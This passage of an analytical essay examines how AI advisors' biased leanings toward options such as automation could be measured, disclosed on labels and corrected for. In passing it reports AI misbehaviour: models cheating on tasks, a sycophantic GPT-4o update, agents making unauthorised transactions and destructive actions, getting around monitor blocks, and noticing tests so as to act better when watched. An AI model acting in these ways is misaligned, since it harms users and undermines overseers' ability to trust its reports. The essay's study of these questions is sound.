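Models have done better at stating how much weight they give to each factor in a choice. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters who each choose between two options of the same kind, such as two condos for Macbeth. The options differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character has a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 of these choices without showing them any weights. They then used a further set of the models' choices to infer the weights the models had learned, and asked the models in separate conversations to state those weights.

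The stated weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the fine-tuned models weren't relying on common sense about condos. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters. Correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75, close to the figure of about 0.80 that Plunkett and colleagues cite as the best for people reporting their own weights.

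This training also helped with preferences that nobody had put into the models. When the models chose for 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. Common sense is a more serious rival explanation here, because a model that assumes most people like large condos will favour them and also report a high weight on size. Asking a different model to guess the weights, as Blandfort and Pawar did with rates, would help show how much of the accuracy comes from self-knowledge.

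A weight may be easier to report than a rate because it affects every choice the model makes. A lean could also be a weight. Suppose the housing-benefit model weighs each proposal on cost, speed, errors, ease of appeal and whether an AI system does the work. If it gave the last factor a weight of 30 and could report this, the official would learn something useful, although she would still need test cases to know how often that weight changes the recommendation. But a preference about whether AI does the work is a more sensitive subject than ceiling height, and a model trained to sound neutral about AI might report a weight of zero.

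Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning on the choices might, as a side effect, have taught the models to give matching reports that don't draw on whatever produces the choices. This matters in practice because a report learned separately could stay the same when the behaviour changes.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the difference inside the network. They trained open models from the Qwen3 family on the same kind of choices but never on reports. Early in training, the largest model's choices already followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. Later in training the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, so accurate reporting emerged long after the behaviour. Smaller models learned to choose about as well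 but did not learn to report accurately, and two of them ended up reporting weights that were negatively correlated with the ones they used.

The researchers reasoned that if a report comes from the real cause of a choice, the model should use much the same components to choose and to report. They built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair made good choices, but only one reported its weights accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then scored how similar the two patterns were, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and inaccurate ones 0.08 (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.16 to 0.36). They also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and measured the effect on the other. Accurate reporters needed between one-twelfth and one-eighth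 as many components to recover the same share of the full effect.

If this worked for ordinary tendencies, an auditor could check whether a model's statement about its lean shares a cause with its recommendations, even if nobody could measure the lean. Atkinson and colleagues' method can't yet do this. The two groups' scores overlap, so the method can tell the groups apart but can't reliably classify a single model, and a low score is only weak evidence against a report. The task involved five weights that the researchers had set themselves, and the signature comes from small add-on modules for a single model. An auditor would also need access to the model's internals, which a ministry renting a commercial model doesn't have.

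Shared components wouldn't guarantee that a report is about the right thing, either. In the experiments by Martorell and Bianchi, a model's rating of a state such as interest was tied more closely to that state than to any other in only 9 of 32 cases. A model's statement about delegation could similarly reflect general enthusiasm for technology.

### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI's *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to follow its answer with a second output, a "confession", rewarded only for honesty. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), they compare this to an anonymous tip line on which a model can turn itself in. A model that cheated on the task keeps any reward it got for cheating and earns another for admitting it. They hypothesise that a model trained this way will learn to confess as honestly as possible. They also examine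 the effect of the training and make preliminary comparisons with monitoring a model's written reasoning.

The design removes a reason to hide misconduct, but it only addresses misconduct that the model can find in its own work. If the housing-benefit model invented a cost figure, or followed a hidden instruction to promote one vendor's software, a confession could reveal it. The hidden instruction resembles the consultant's fee because it has a definite source and the model can see it when it answers.

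A model can't confess a lean it hasn't noticed. If it broke no rule and hid no doubt in the 32 cases where it wrongly recommended the handover, its honest confession in each case would be that nothing went wrong. An official could read a hundred such confessions and not learn that the model leans by 30 points.

Changing what the reward covers wouldn't help much. The scorer still has to judge whether a confession is honest, and a confession that reports no problem is about as hard to check as the advice itself. To reward a model for reporting its lean, the scorer would need the recommendation rate and the reference rate. Anyone with those two numbers has already measured the lean, and training the model to report it brings back the risk that the training will change the lean.

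### Letting the model quote its record

The remaining option is to show the model its test results. Blandfort and Pawar gave models their own measured rates in some conditions and asked them to predict the others. The average correlation was +0.19, compared with +0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation. Claude Sonnet 4, a separate model, reached +0.28 with the same records (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.02 to 0.19). The records improved the predictions, but the models had no advantage in using them to predict their own behaviour.

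Claude Sonnet 4 might just be better at this kind of prediction, so the researchers also had six models read their own records and one another's. The models' predictions correlated with the measured rates at +0.24 when they read their own record and +0.25 when they read another model's. Telling them whose record they were reading made no difference.

Records were more useful for some tendencies than others. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions scored +0.66 for lying under pressure and +0.48 for picking a wrong answer that earns more points, but −0.04 for discrimination. A record of advice on housing benefit may therefore do little to help a model predict advice on parking fines. But the models in these experiments had to predict rates that the record left out. If the ministry's record already covers its own kind of case, the model only has to find the right line and repeat it.

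Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a system able to look up its own behavioural record could make accurate statements about itself without introspection. The housing-benefit model could tell the official that, in tests on 100 similar proposals, it recommended the handover for 80, and that the handover was right for 50 of the 100. The model can disclose this lean even though it could not have discovered it itself, because someone else has measured it. The record also supplies the reference rate, here 50 in 100.

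The model might still quote the line for routine renewals when the official asks about disputed claims, or soften the figure, since self-reports tend to be flattering. The first error is easy to test for by checking how often the model picks the right line for sample questions. Ordinary software can prevent the second by printing the line exactly as it appears in the record. If the software fetches the line only after the model has written its recommendation, the figure can't influence that recommendation, though it will remain in the model's context for later questions in the same conversation.

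A record, like a memorised figure, goes out of date when the developer updates the model. But correcting a record means running the cases again and replacing a number. This doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't change the advice that the number describes.

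## What developers publish about their models' tendencies

Somebody has to compile a record of a model's tendencies before the model's answers can include it, and few ministries have the staff to run hundreds of test cases on every system they use. Developers already test their models and publish some of the results in system cards. Several cards from 2026 report measurements of behaviour similar to a lean in advice, which gives some idea of what a developer's tendency label would look like.

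### What recent system cards measure

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of emotional reliance, in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies, and Astra scored higher than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests don't measure the kind of reliance that concerns the ministry, since a model could keep users at a healthy emotional distance and still advise every agency to automate. OpenAI also built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

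Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 has a section on bias with tests for political even-handedness, stereotypes in answers to questions about people, and election integrity. Its card for Claude Opus 4.8, from a month earlier, lists the same three tests. Its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 also describes an investigation of sycophancy. Sycophancy is a tendency in advice, but its direction depends on what the user seems to want. The official couldn't learn from a low sycophancy score which way the model leans when she has no view of her own.

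Other developers organise their cards mainly around dangers and technical faults. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) measures the model's behaviour under two headings, malicious use and loss of control. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* lists hallucinations, occasional slowness and a knowledge cutoff among the model's known limitations, and refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more.

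An official is more likely to read a summary than a full card. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the Astra launch in seven points on cyberattacks, attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, alignment, two aspects of monitoring, behaviour in browsers and workplaces, and high-risk requests. None of them addresses which options the model tends to recommend.

Cards also tend to compare a new model with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model's risks partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI reports most of Astra's results beside Sol's. Such comparisons are sensible for finding new problems, but they can't show a lean. If the previous model recommended the handover in 90 of the ministry's hundred cases and the new one recommends it in 80, the developer could truthfully report a 10-point improvement even though the new model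 still leans toward the handover by 30 points.

Researchers outside the companies have measured some tendencies in models' advice more directly. Dubash and Friedler, for example, found that models rank their own makers' products too high. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Your Choice of AI Shapes Your Decisions* describes a study in which eight models advised a manager whose colleague, in a job with serious responsibilities, showed signs of being impaired at work. The models could recommend handling the matter informally or reporting it through official channels, a milder form of escalation than threatening a rival. The researchers varied the profession, the level of risk, the strength of the evidence and whether the manager had a duty to report.

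In its standard mode, Mistral never recommended a formal report, even when patients or air passengers might be in danger. Gemini's advice shifted quickly toward formal action as the risk rose. Across the models, possible physical harm influenced the advice most, and an explicit duty to report made little difference once the level of risk was clear. A manager who read this on a label would know to check her reporting duties herself, whichever model she had asked.

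### One published score taken apart

Political even-handedness is the published measure that most resembles a lean, because it compares how a model treats two sides. Anthropic described its method in November 2025. It wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, mostly from American politics. Each pair requested the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as an argument that a health-care law works and an argument that it doesn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two answers were equally thorough, engaged and well supported. Anthropic had other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, regrade some of the answers, an important check because Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the models tested.

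Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The four highest scores are too close to rank with confidence. With 1,350 pairs, a score of 94% has a margin of error of at least 1.3 points either way, and more if pairs on the same topic tend to get similar grades.

The test setup further weakens the comparison. Anthropic tested GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts, while its own recent system prompts include instructions to be even-handed. Anthropic says these instructions can make a substantial difference. An agency that connects to Claude through its own software and writes its own system prompt can't assume it will get the published 94%.

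The larger problem for someone taking advice is that the score doesn't show which side a model favours. A model that scores 94% treats about 6 pairs in 100 unevenly. It might favour the left in all six, the right in all six, or each side in three. These cases call for different corrections but produce the same score. A reader can use the score to avoid a low-scoring model, but not to adjust the advice of a model she already has.

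Another reason the method would miss a lean toward delegation is that it tests how evenly a model argues the two sides, while the official needs to know how evenly it recommends them. Suppose a developer asked its model to argue for handing over the benefit claims and then for keeping the caseworkers. The model might write two equally good memos and score 100%, yet still recommend the handover in 80 cases out of 100 when asked which course to take.

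*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis of cards from four developers, offers a good standard for judging such scores. It argues that an outside reader should be able to follow a card from measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to what the developer did about the problem, and finally to the remaining risk. Anthropic's score does well on the first step because it comes with a description of the cases and the grader. The last step is harder because any political lean would be in the remaining 6%.

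### What the law requires

Developers publish much of this material voluntarily, and not always on time. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which critics saw as a breach of promises it had made to the US government and at an international summit. When the card appeared, a governance expert called it meagre. Fortune also reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because, it said, the model wasn't a frontier model. A ministry doesn't necessarily use a frontier model, so it may be relying on the model with the least documentation.

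American federal purchasing rules come closest to requiring developers to disclose a model's leanings, though only political ones. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on what he called "woke AI", which limits the language models that federal agencies may buy. The models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into them unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the requirement to be transparent about such judgements by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

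The White House budget office followed in December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04, which gives guidance to agencies. At a minimum, agencies must obtain an acceptable-use policy, a model or system card, resources for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. They can also ask for more detail, including the results of tests for bias. This gives developers a commercial reason to measure political leanings. But a preference for giving work to software isn't partisan in the ordinary sense, and it isn't intentional if the model picked it up from its training text, so a vendor could comply in full without counting how often its model recommends automation.

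The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep a technical file that includes evaluation results, and to show it to regulators on request. They must also give companies that build products on the model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. The Act doesn't require anyone to show either document to the official who reads the model's advice. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The model that the ministry downloads and runs itself may therefore come without either document.

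The Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems take effect later. The developer of such a system must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances in which it may cause harm. Software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits counts as high-risk, so the ministry would receive this information about the system it is thinking of buying. The model that advised it to buy that system probably isn't high-risk, because the Act defines the category by a list of uses that doesn't include advice on how to organise an office.

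A rule for American health software went further, because it put the developer's label where the person taking the advice could see it. In 2024 the federal office for health information technology issued a rule, known as HTI-1, on the decision-support tools in certified medical-records software. Such a tool might estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, for example. For tools that make predictions, the software had to offer its users 31 *source attributes* in plain language. These included:

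- the tool's purpose and the uses its developer advised against
- the data behind it
- how the developer had checked it for fairness
- its measured accuracy
- the schedule for updating and rechecking it

The rule set no minimum standard of accuracy or fairness. It relied on hospitals and clinicians to read the information and judge for themselves. Developers could also mark some attributes as unavailable, including tests on data from elsewhere and evidence about patients' outcomes. These attributes come closest to giving readers a reference point. A clinician would want to know, for example, whether a sepsis tool that works well on its developer's own data gives too many warnings at a different hospital.

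In December 2025 the same office proposed removing the source attributes as part of HTI-5, a wider deregulatory proposal. The office argued mainly that the certification rules burdened developers and got in the way of innovation. The rule governed what the software had to make available, so a product could comply even if no clinician ever opened the label. Finding out whether the labels worked would require knowing how often clinicians looked at them, and whether those who looked overruled the tool more often in the cases where it was weak. If busy clinicians seldom open a label with 31 entries, that is a stronger reason to show them less, at the right moment, than to stop collecting the information, which a hospital's purchasing committee could still use.

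### How an accurate label can mislead

Even if a developer publishes a label and every number in it is correct, the official can still misjudge the advice she will get.

The way a test is scored can change which model looks best. OpenAI tests its models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and adjusts the scores to a length of 2,000 characters because longer answers tend to score higher. On the main version of the test, scores fall by 2.99 points for every 500 characters above that length and rise at the same rate below it. GPT-5.6 Terra had a higher raw score than Astra, at 58.7 against 56.9, but its answers averaged 2,285 characters and Astra's averaged 1,760. After the adjustment, Astra leads by 58.3 to 57.0. OpenAI has good reasons for adjusting and gives both sets of figures in its card, but a short label would have room for only one set, and either would be accurate.

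A label for the housing-benefit model would involve similar choices, such as whether to compare the model with a panel of technology managers or a panel of caseworkers. If the managers would have recommended the handover in 75 cases and the caseworkers in 45, the model's 80 recommendations would show a lean of 5 points relative to the managers or 35 relative to the caseworkers.

Another of OpenAI's tests combines the problems of averages and system prompts. Models worked in simulated offices with email, web browsing and sales software, and the researchers counted harmful outcomes that nobody had asked for. They ran the tests with and without a *confirmation policy*, instructions on when the model must stop and ask the user for approval.

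| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra without policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Users get the policy by default, so 8% would be a reasonable figure to put on a label for Sol. But a customer who replaced the default instructions with its own could have a model that causes harm more than twice as often. The overall figure also doesn't show how much the risk depends on the task. Without the policy, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38% of the relevant tests and took destructive actions in about 3%. OpenAI publishes all of these figures, and for a customer who plans to let the model make purchases, the relevant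 row of the table is the second rather than the first.

Instructions can't always correct a tendency, either. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a developer's training limits how far any customer can move a model's recommendations. Let p₀ be the share of runs in which the model recommends its preferred option when someone asks about the same case repeatedly, in neutral terms. Let κ be the amount of change that the training still allows, measured by how far the new distribution of answers is from the original one. Bringing the model to an even split between two options requires

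κ ≥ ½ ln[1 / (4p₀(1 − p₀))].

The right-hand side is 0.51 if the model chose its preferred option in 90% of runs, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. So a model that almost always gives the same answer needs several times as much room to change as one that gives it 90% of the time. Customers can't look up κ and have to infer it from how the model responds to pressure.

Park tested this with 20 two-way decisions, using GPT, Claude, and versions of Meta's Llama from before and after alignment training. The trained Llama was much less able than the untrained one to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. The commercial models were at least as rigid. Some rigidity is useful because it stops customers from extracting dangerous recommendations, and Park acknowledges a trade-off between safety and flexibility. For the ministry, this means a recommendation rate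 isn't enough. A lean is a minor nuisance if it disappears when the system prompt asks for equal weight on both options, but it is a reason to choose another advisor if it persists under every instruction. A label could report the rate with and without the instruction to weigh both options equally.

Settings that a user barely notices can affect a model's advice as much as instructions do. INSEAD Knowledge reports that, in the study of impaired colleagues, Mistral advised handling a dangerous aviation case informally, but advised immediate escalation when the researchers switched it to a thinking mode. A label describing Mistral as reluctant to escalate would be accurate only with that mode off.

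### Labels that go out of date

Even a label that covers all of this describes only the version the developer tested. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Its name stayed the same, so an official with an accurate label from March would have had no reason to think the label was out of date.

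According to techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*, OpenAI's standard evaluations and user trials gave good results before the update was released, although some expert testers felt that the model seemed slightly off. The company thought that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. It also admitted that none of the tests it used to decide whether a model was ready for release specifically measured sycophancy. A tendency to favor delegation could go undetected in the same way, and users would be slower to notice it than flattery, which is irritating, because a recommendation to automate looks like ordinary advice.

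Developers also release variants of a model, and a single label may not fit them all. When Google said that it would publish a full safety report once per model family, the expert who had criticised the Gemini 2.5 Pro card objected that versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original. A ministry would buy a version adapted for public administration, which could differ just as much.

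Developers change their tests as well as their models. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and revised it several times by the end of the month. It corrected Astra's HealthBench scores after finding a mistake in the setup, and added results from slightly updated versions of five alignment tests. One of these measures how often a model tries to get around a block after a second model has rejected its action as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs on the original test and 7.3% on the updated one. In another test, the share of cases in which Sol attacked a decoy system rose from 55.4% to 59.6%. Sol was included only as a comparison, and a reader who saw its figures change could easily think the model had changed rather than the test.

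OpenAI says readers generally shouldn't compare scores across its cards, because policies, graders and data all change. This limits what anyone can learn by collecting labels over time. If the housing-benefit model's label shows 80% this year and 72% next year, the ministry can't tell whether the advice has improved unless the developer runs both versions on the same cases. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists when each card was published or last updated, which helps readers spot an old one. A more useful label would also expire automatically when the model changes.

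### What a developer knows that others don't

A developer's label can mislead in many ways, but the developer has advantages in measuring its model that outsiders can't easily match. It can test the model before anyone relies on it, compare versions from different stages of training, and switch off individual safeguards to see what they do. It also knows when it has changed something.

The developer also has records of what people ask. To predict how Astra would behave as a coding assistant, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to the final turn, had both Sol and Astra produce that turn, and checked the results with an automated monitor, which flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. A developer could replay real requests for advice in the same way, with users' permission, and count how often each version recommends giving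 work to AI. This would avoid relying on invented test cases that don't resemble the ministry's, though the developer would still need a reference point to measure how far the advice leans towards AI.

Replaying requests also has weaknesses. OpenAI warns that results from its own staff's tasks don't directly measure how the model behaves with customers. The model's written reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of Astra's replays, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations. An advisor that detects a test of its neutrality might give more neutral advice than usual.

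Outside testers usually get less time and access than developers do. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see its reasoning for only two of them. At the highest reasoning setting, the model expressed awareness that it was being tested in about half of Apollo's samples. Because of this and the limited time and access, Apollo declined to treat the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence about the model. The public knows about Apollo's caution because OpenAI included it in the card, which developers don't have to do.

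Outside researchers are better placed than developers to compare companies' models. The INSEAD researchers could give eight models the same case and report that one never recommended a formal report, while a developer has little reason to advertise that a rival gives better advice. Developers can also test each other's models, and VentureBeat reported that OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025. Each company had the expertise to run the tests. Each also had a stake in making the other's models look bad rather than good, but the other could answer its findings in public.

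When testing whether a model leans toward delegation, it may be best for outsiders to choose the cases and the reference point, and for the developer to run the tests on every new version. The developer's commercial stake does the most damage when it influences the choice of cases and reference point. A company that profits from automation could pick cases in which automation is usually right, and a model that recommended it 80% of the time would then appear to have good judgement.

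### Why publish a lean instead of removing it

If a developer knows that its model recommends the handover too often, the obvious response is to retrain it. Anthropic does something like this for politics by rewarding Claude during training for answers that fit traits such as even-handedness. A label disclosing a known fault could look like an excuse for not fixing it, and sometimes would be, but developers also have better reasons to publish one.

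Removing a model's lean can make some of its advice worse. The housing-benefit model recommends the handover in 48 of the 50 cases where the handover is right and in 32 of the 50 where it is wrong. Suppose retraining makes the model recommend the handover less often but no better at telling good cases from bad, and those numbers fall to 38 and 12. The model would then fail to recommend the handover in 12 of the cases where it is right, up from 2.

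| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations to hand over | 80 | 50 |
| Lean | +30 points | 0 |
| Wrong recommendations | 34 | 24 |
| "Yes" answers that are right | 60% | 76% |
| "No" answers that are right | 90% | 76% |

The retrained model no longer leans toward one answer and makes fewer mistakes, but its "no" answers are less reliable than before. Retraining is still the better choice if wrongly dismissing the caseworkers is the worse mistake. A customer who mainly wanted a quick way to rule out bad proposals might have preferred the old model with a label disclosing its lean.

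The recommendation rate that counts as having no lean also differs between customers. A model retrained to recommend the handover in half of all cases suits a ministry where the handover is right half the time. In a ministry whose offices already have good digital records, the handover might be right in 75 cases out of 100, and the same model would lean against it by 25 percentage points. A developer that sells one model to both ministries can't train it to match each of them, but it can publish the model's rate and the kind of cases used to measure it. Each ministry can then compare that rate with how often the handover is right in its own cases.

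Some tendencies are deliberate. A developer may want its model to recommend human review of any decision that could leave a family without a home, even where software makes fewer errors. Park regards such choices as values that customers take on without seeing them or being able to renegotiate them. Publishing the choice at least lets the ministry see it. A developer may also discover a tendency shortly before a launch, publish it, and fix it in the next version.

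Developers have strong reasons not to publish. Competitors can quote a published figure, and customers can cite it in a complaint. It also establishes what the developer knew, which matters if courts come to expect an AI agent to pass on facts that its developer "knows" or "should know". The easiest way to avoid these risks is never to run the test. Because a lean toward delegation brings in sales, the developer has less reason to look for it than for a tendency that annoys users.

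Developers do publish unwelcome results. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents. OpenAI reported that Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, though Astra did better overall. Both companies had already committed to reporting on these subjects, so an omission would have been noticeable. Buyers can also create pressure to publish. Anthropic published its even-handedness scores at a time when, as Fortune (2025) noted, the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI" and had restricted what federal agencies could buy. A government that wanted to know whether AI advisors lean toward delegation could similarly make measuring this a condition of purchase.

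Such a condition would change which numbers developers publish. If developers train away the leans they measure and can fix, most published leans will be small, and the large ones will be among those nobody has measured. Training against a particular test can also improve the score on that test more than it improves the advice. OpenAI guards against this in parts of the Astra card by using tests it built after training finished, including the one in which a second model blocks an unsafe action. A buyer could ask for the same protection, with some of the benefit cases kept from the developer until the model is final.

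## How a principal should adjust for a stated tendency

An official who reads that her model leans toward the handover by 30 points needs to know how far the one recommendation in front of her should change her view. She can't subtract 30 from it, because the figure describes the model's recommendations across many cases. Probability theory gives an exact answer for someone who discounts perfectly. Few people do, as the experiments with commissions showed, but the calculation still shows when knowing about a lean is useful and what a label has to contain.

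### From a recommendation to a probability

The calculation uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A probability of 40% is odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. The likelihood ratio then tells the official how to update:

odds after the advice = odds before the advice × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the ministry then considers handovers for its other benefits, where a handover is right in 40% of cases, and it can consult either of two models. A balanced model recommends a handover in 80% of the cases where a handover is right and 20% of the cases where a handover is wrong. For a leaning model, the figures are 95% and 60%.

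| | Balanced model | Leaning model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations to hand over, per 100 cases | 44 | 74 |
| Likelihood ratio of a "yes" | 80 / 20 = 4 | 95 / 60 = 1.58 |
| Official's confidence after a "yes" | 73% | 51% |
| Likelihood ratio of a "no" | 20 / 80 = 0.25 | 5 / 40 = 0.125 |
| Official's confidence after a "no" | 14% | 8% |

As with the original housing-benefit model, the lean makes a "yes" weaker evidence and a "no" stronger.

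The principal should start from her own estimate for the case, made before she reads the advice, because an estimate made afterwards may already reflect it. If this office's records are unusually good, she might start at 60% instead of 40%, and a "yes" from the leaning model would then raise her estimate to 70%.

### When the lean changes the decision

How confident she needs to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a wrong handover does 3 units of harm and wrongly keeping the caseworkers does 2. If her confidence in the handover is p, the expected harm is 3(1 − p) from handing over and 2p from keeping the caseworkers. Handing over has the lower expected harm only if p is above 60%. Her confidence is above 60% after a "yes" from the balanced model, but not after one from the leaning model.

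An official who knows nothing about the lean would probably follow either model. Over 100 cases, following the balanced model leads to 12 wrong handovers and 8 missed ones, for a total loss of 52. Following the leaning model leads to 36 wrong handovers and 2 missed ones, for a loss of 112. If she kept the caseworkers every time, she would miss 40 good handovers, for a loss of 80. So the leaning model is worse than no advisor for someone who trusts it, and knowing about the lean lets her ignore it and reduce her loss from 112 to 80.

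The same model can be valuable to a different official. With a threshold of 60%, its advice can change the decision of anyone who starts out 49% to 92% confident. For the balanced model, the range is 27% to 86%. A model that leans toward automation is therefore most useful to people who already want to automate, since its rare objections ought to stop them.

In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) proves a general condition for deferring to help. In the model, a principal can make a two-way decision herself or leave it to an agent who has private information but uses a different probability cut-off for acting. Xu's agent is a human working with an algorithm, but the mathematics also applies to a language model. Deferring helps the principal only if the agent's information could put the probability either below both parties' cut-offs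 or above both.

A better-informed agent can be worse for a principal who always defers. Suppose a model recommends the handover whenever it estimates the probability at above 45%, but the official needs 60%. If its information only moves its estimate between 35% and 44%, it never recommends a handover and does no harm. With better information, its estimate might move between 30% and 55%, and it would start recommending handovers that she would reject if she had the same information. Making a model more capable therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the need for a label.

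### What a bare recommendation rate reveals

A label may give only the leaning model's recommendation rate, 74%, without saying how often its recommendations are right. That still tells the official something. The handover is right in 40 of every 100 cases, and the model recommends it in 74. Even if those 74 include all 40 good ones, only 54% of its recommendations can be right. In general,

highest possible confidence after a "yes" = share of cases where the option is right / recommendation rate.

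The model would also have this rate if it recommended 74% of good handovers and 74% of bad ones. A "yes" would then carry no information, and her confidence would stay at 40%. Her confidence after a "yes" should therefore be between 40% and 54%, unless the model is more likely to recommend bad handovers than good ones.

With a threshold of 60%, she doesn't need to know more, because no "yes" from this model can justify a handover. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the bare rate of 74% is no longer enough to decide. That rate is consistent with the correct figure of 51%, which would just justify the handover, but it is equally consistent with 42%, which would not.

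This ceiling helps only if a model recommends an option much more often than the option is right. The balanced model's rate of 44% gives a ceiling of 91%, which rules out very little. The rate alone also doesn't show how seriously to take a "no". The leaning model's "no" could mean that the handover is certainly wrong, or it could provide no information.

### Cases unlike the ones on the label

These calculations hold only if the cases used for the label resemble the official's. If they differ in how often the handover is right, she can account for that with her own starting figure, but the recommendation rate will change. In a ministry where the handover is right in 75% of cases, the leaning model would recommend it 86% of the time instead of 74%, even though it behaves the same way in good cases and in bad ones. The 95% and 60% figures are therefore more useful on a label than the 74%.

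The label's rates become misleading if the developer's test cases were easier to judge than the ministry's. Perhaps the developer's bad cases were offices with no digital records at all, and the model recommended a handover in only 20% of them. The ministry's bad cases have subtler faults, and the model recommends a handover in 60% of them. An official who trusted the label would calculate 76% confidence after a "yes", when the right figure is 51%.

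She can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. If she started at 60% because of the vendor's sales figures, and the model's "yes" was also based on those figures, it should raise her estimate by less than the likelihood ratio implies. Second opinions raise the same problem. If two independent models with the leaning model's record both answered "yes", her estimate would rise from 40% to 63%, enough for a handover. But if the models were trained on the same text and always give the same answer, the second "yes" adds nothing and she should stay at 51%.

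### Correcting a number

Advisors also give numbers. A ministry might ask its model what percentage of claims software could settle without help, and learn from the label that such estimates are 6 points too high on average. The obvious correction is to subtract 6, but that removes only the average. The lean also varies from case to case, and the model's answers to the same question vary from one attempt to the next. If these sources of error are unrelated,

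typical error = √(average lean² + case-to-case spread² + noise²),

and subtracting the average removes only the first term under the root. "Typical" here means the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight.

| Average lean | Case-to-case spread | Noise | Typical error before correction | Typical error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 5 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 8.1 | 5.4 |

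The same label, "estimates are 6 points too high on average", could describe both models. Adjusting for this bias reduces the typical error by a third for the model whose bias is steady, but only by a sixth for the one whose bias varies.

The correction can make some estimates worse. A spread of 8 around an average of 6 could mean that the model's estimates are 14 points too high for disputed claims and 2 points too low for renewals, with equal numbers of each. Subtracting 6 from every estimate reduces the typical error on disputed claims from 14.9 to 9.4 but raises it on renewals from 5.4 to 9.4. If the label gave a separate figure for each kind of claim, the official could correct both, and only the noise of 5 would remain. She could reduce that noise by asking several times and averaging the answers.

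She may also have an estimate from her own staff. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes acting on a weighted average:

final figure = α × AI's figure + (1 − α) × reference figure,

where α, between 0 and 1, depends mainly on the AI's validated record and the risk involved, and not on how confident the AI claims to be. In the simplest case, with no average lean left on either side and unrelated errors, the best α is the reference's squared error divided by the sum of both squared errors. If the staff's estimates have a typical error of 7 and the model's corrected estimates 9.4, α is 0.36 and the combined figure has a typical error of 5.6, smaller than either has alone. In Dixon's simulations, always pulling the AI's advice toward the reference worked best when the AI was persistently poor. A policy that kept adjusting the weight did better across a range of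 conditions.

### When stockbrokers had to publish their ratings

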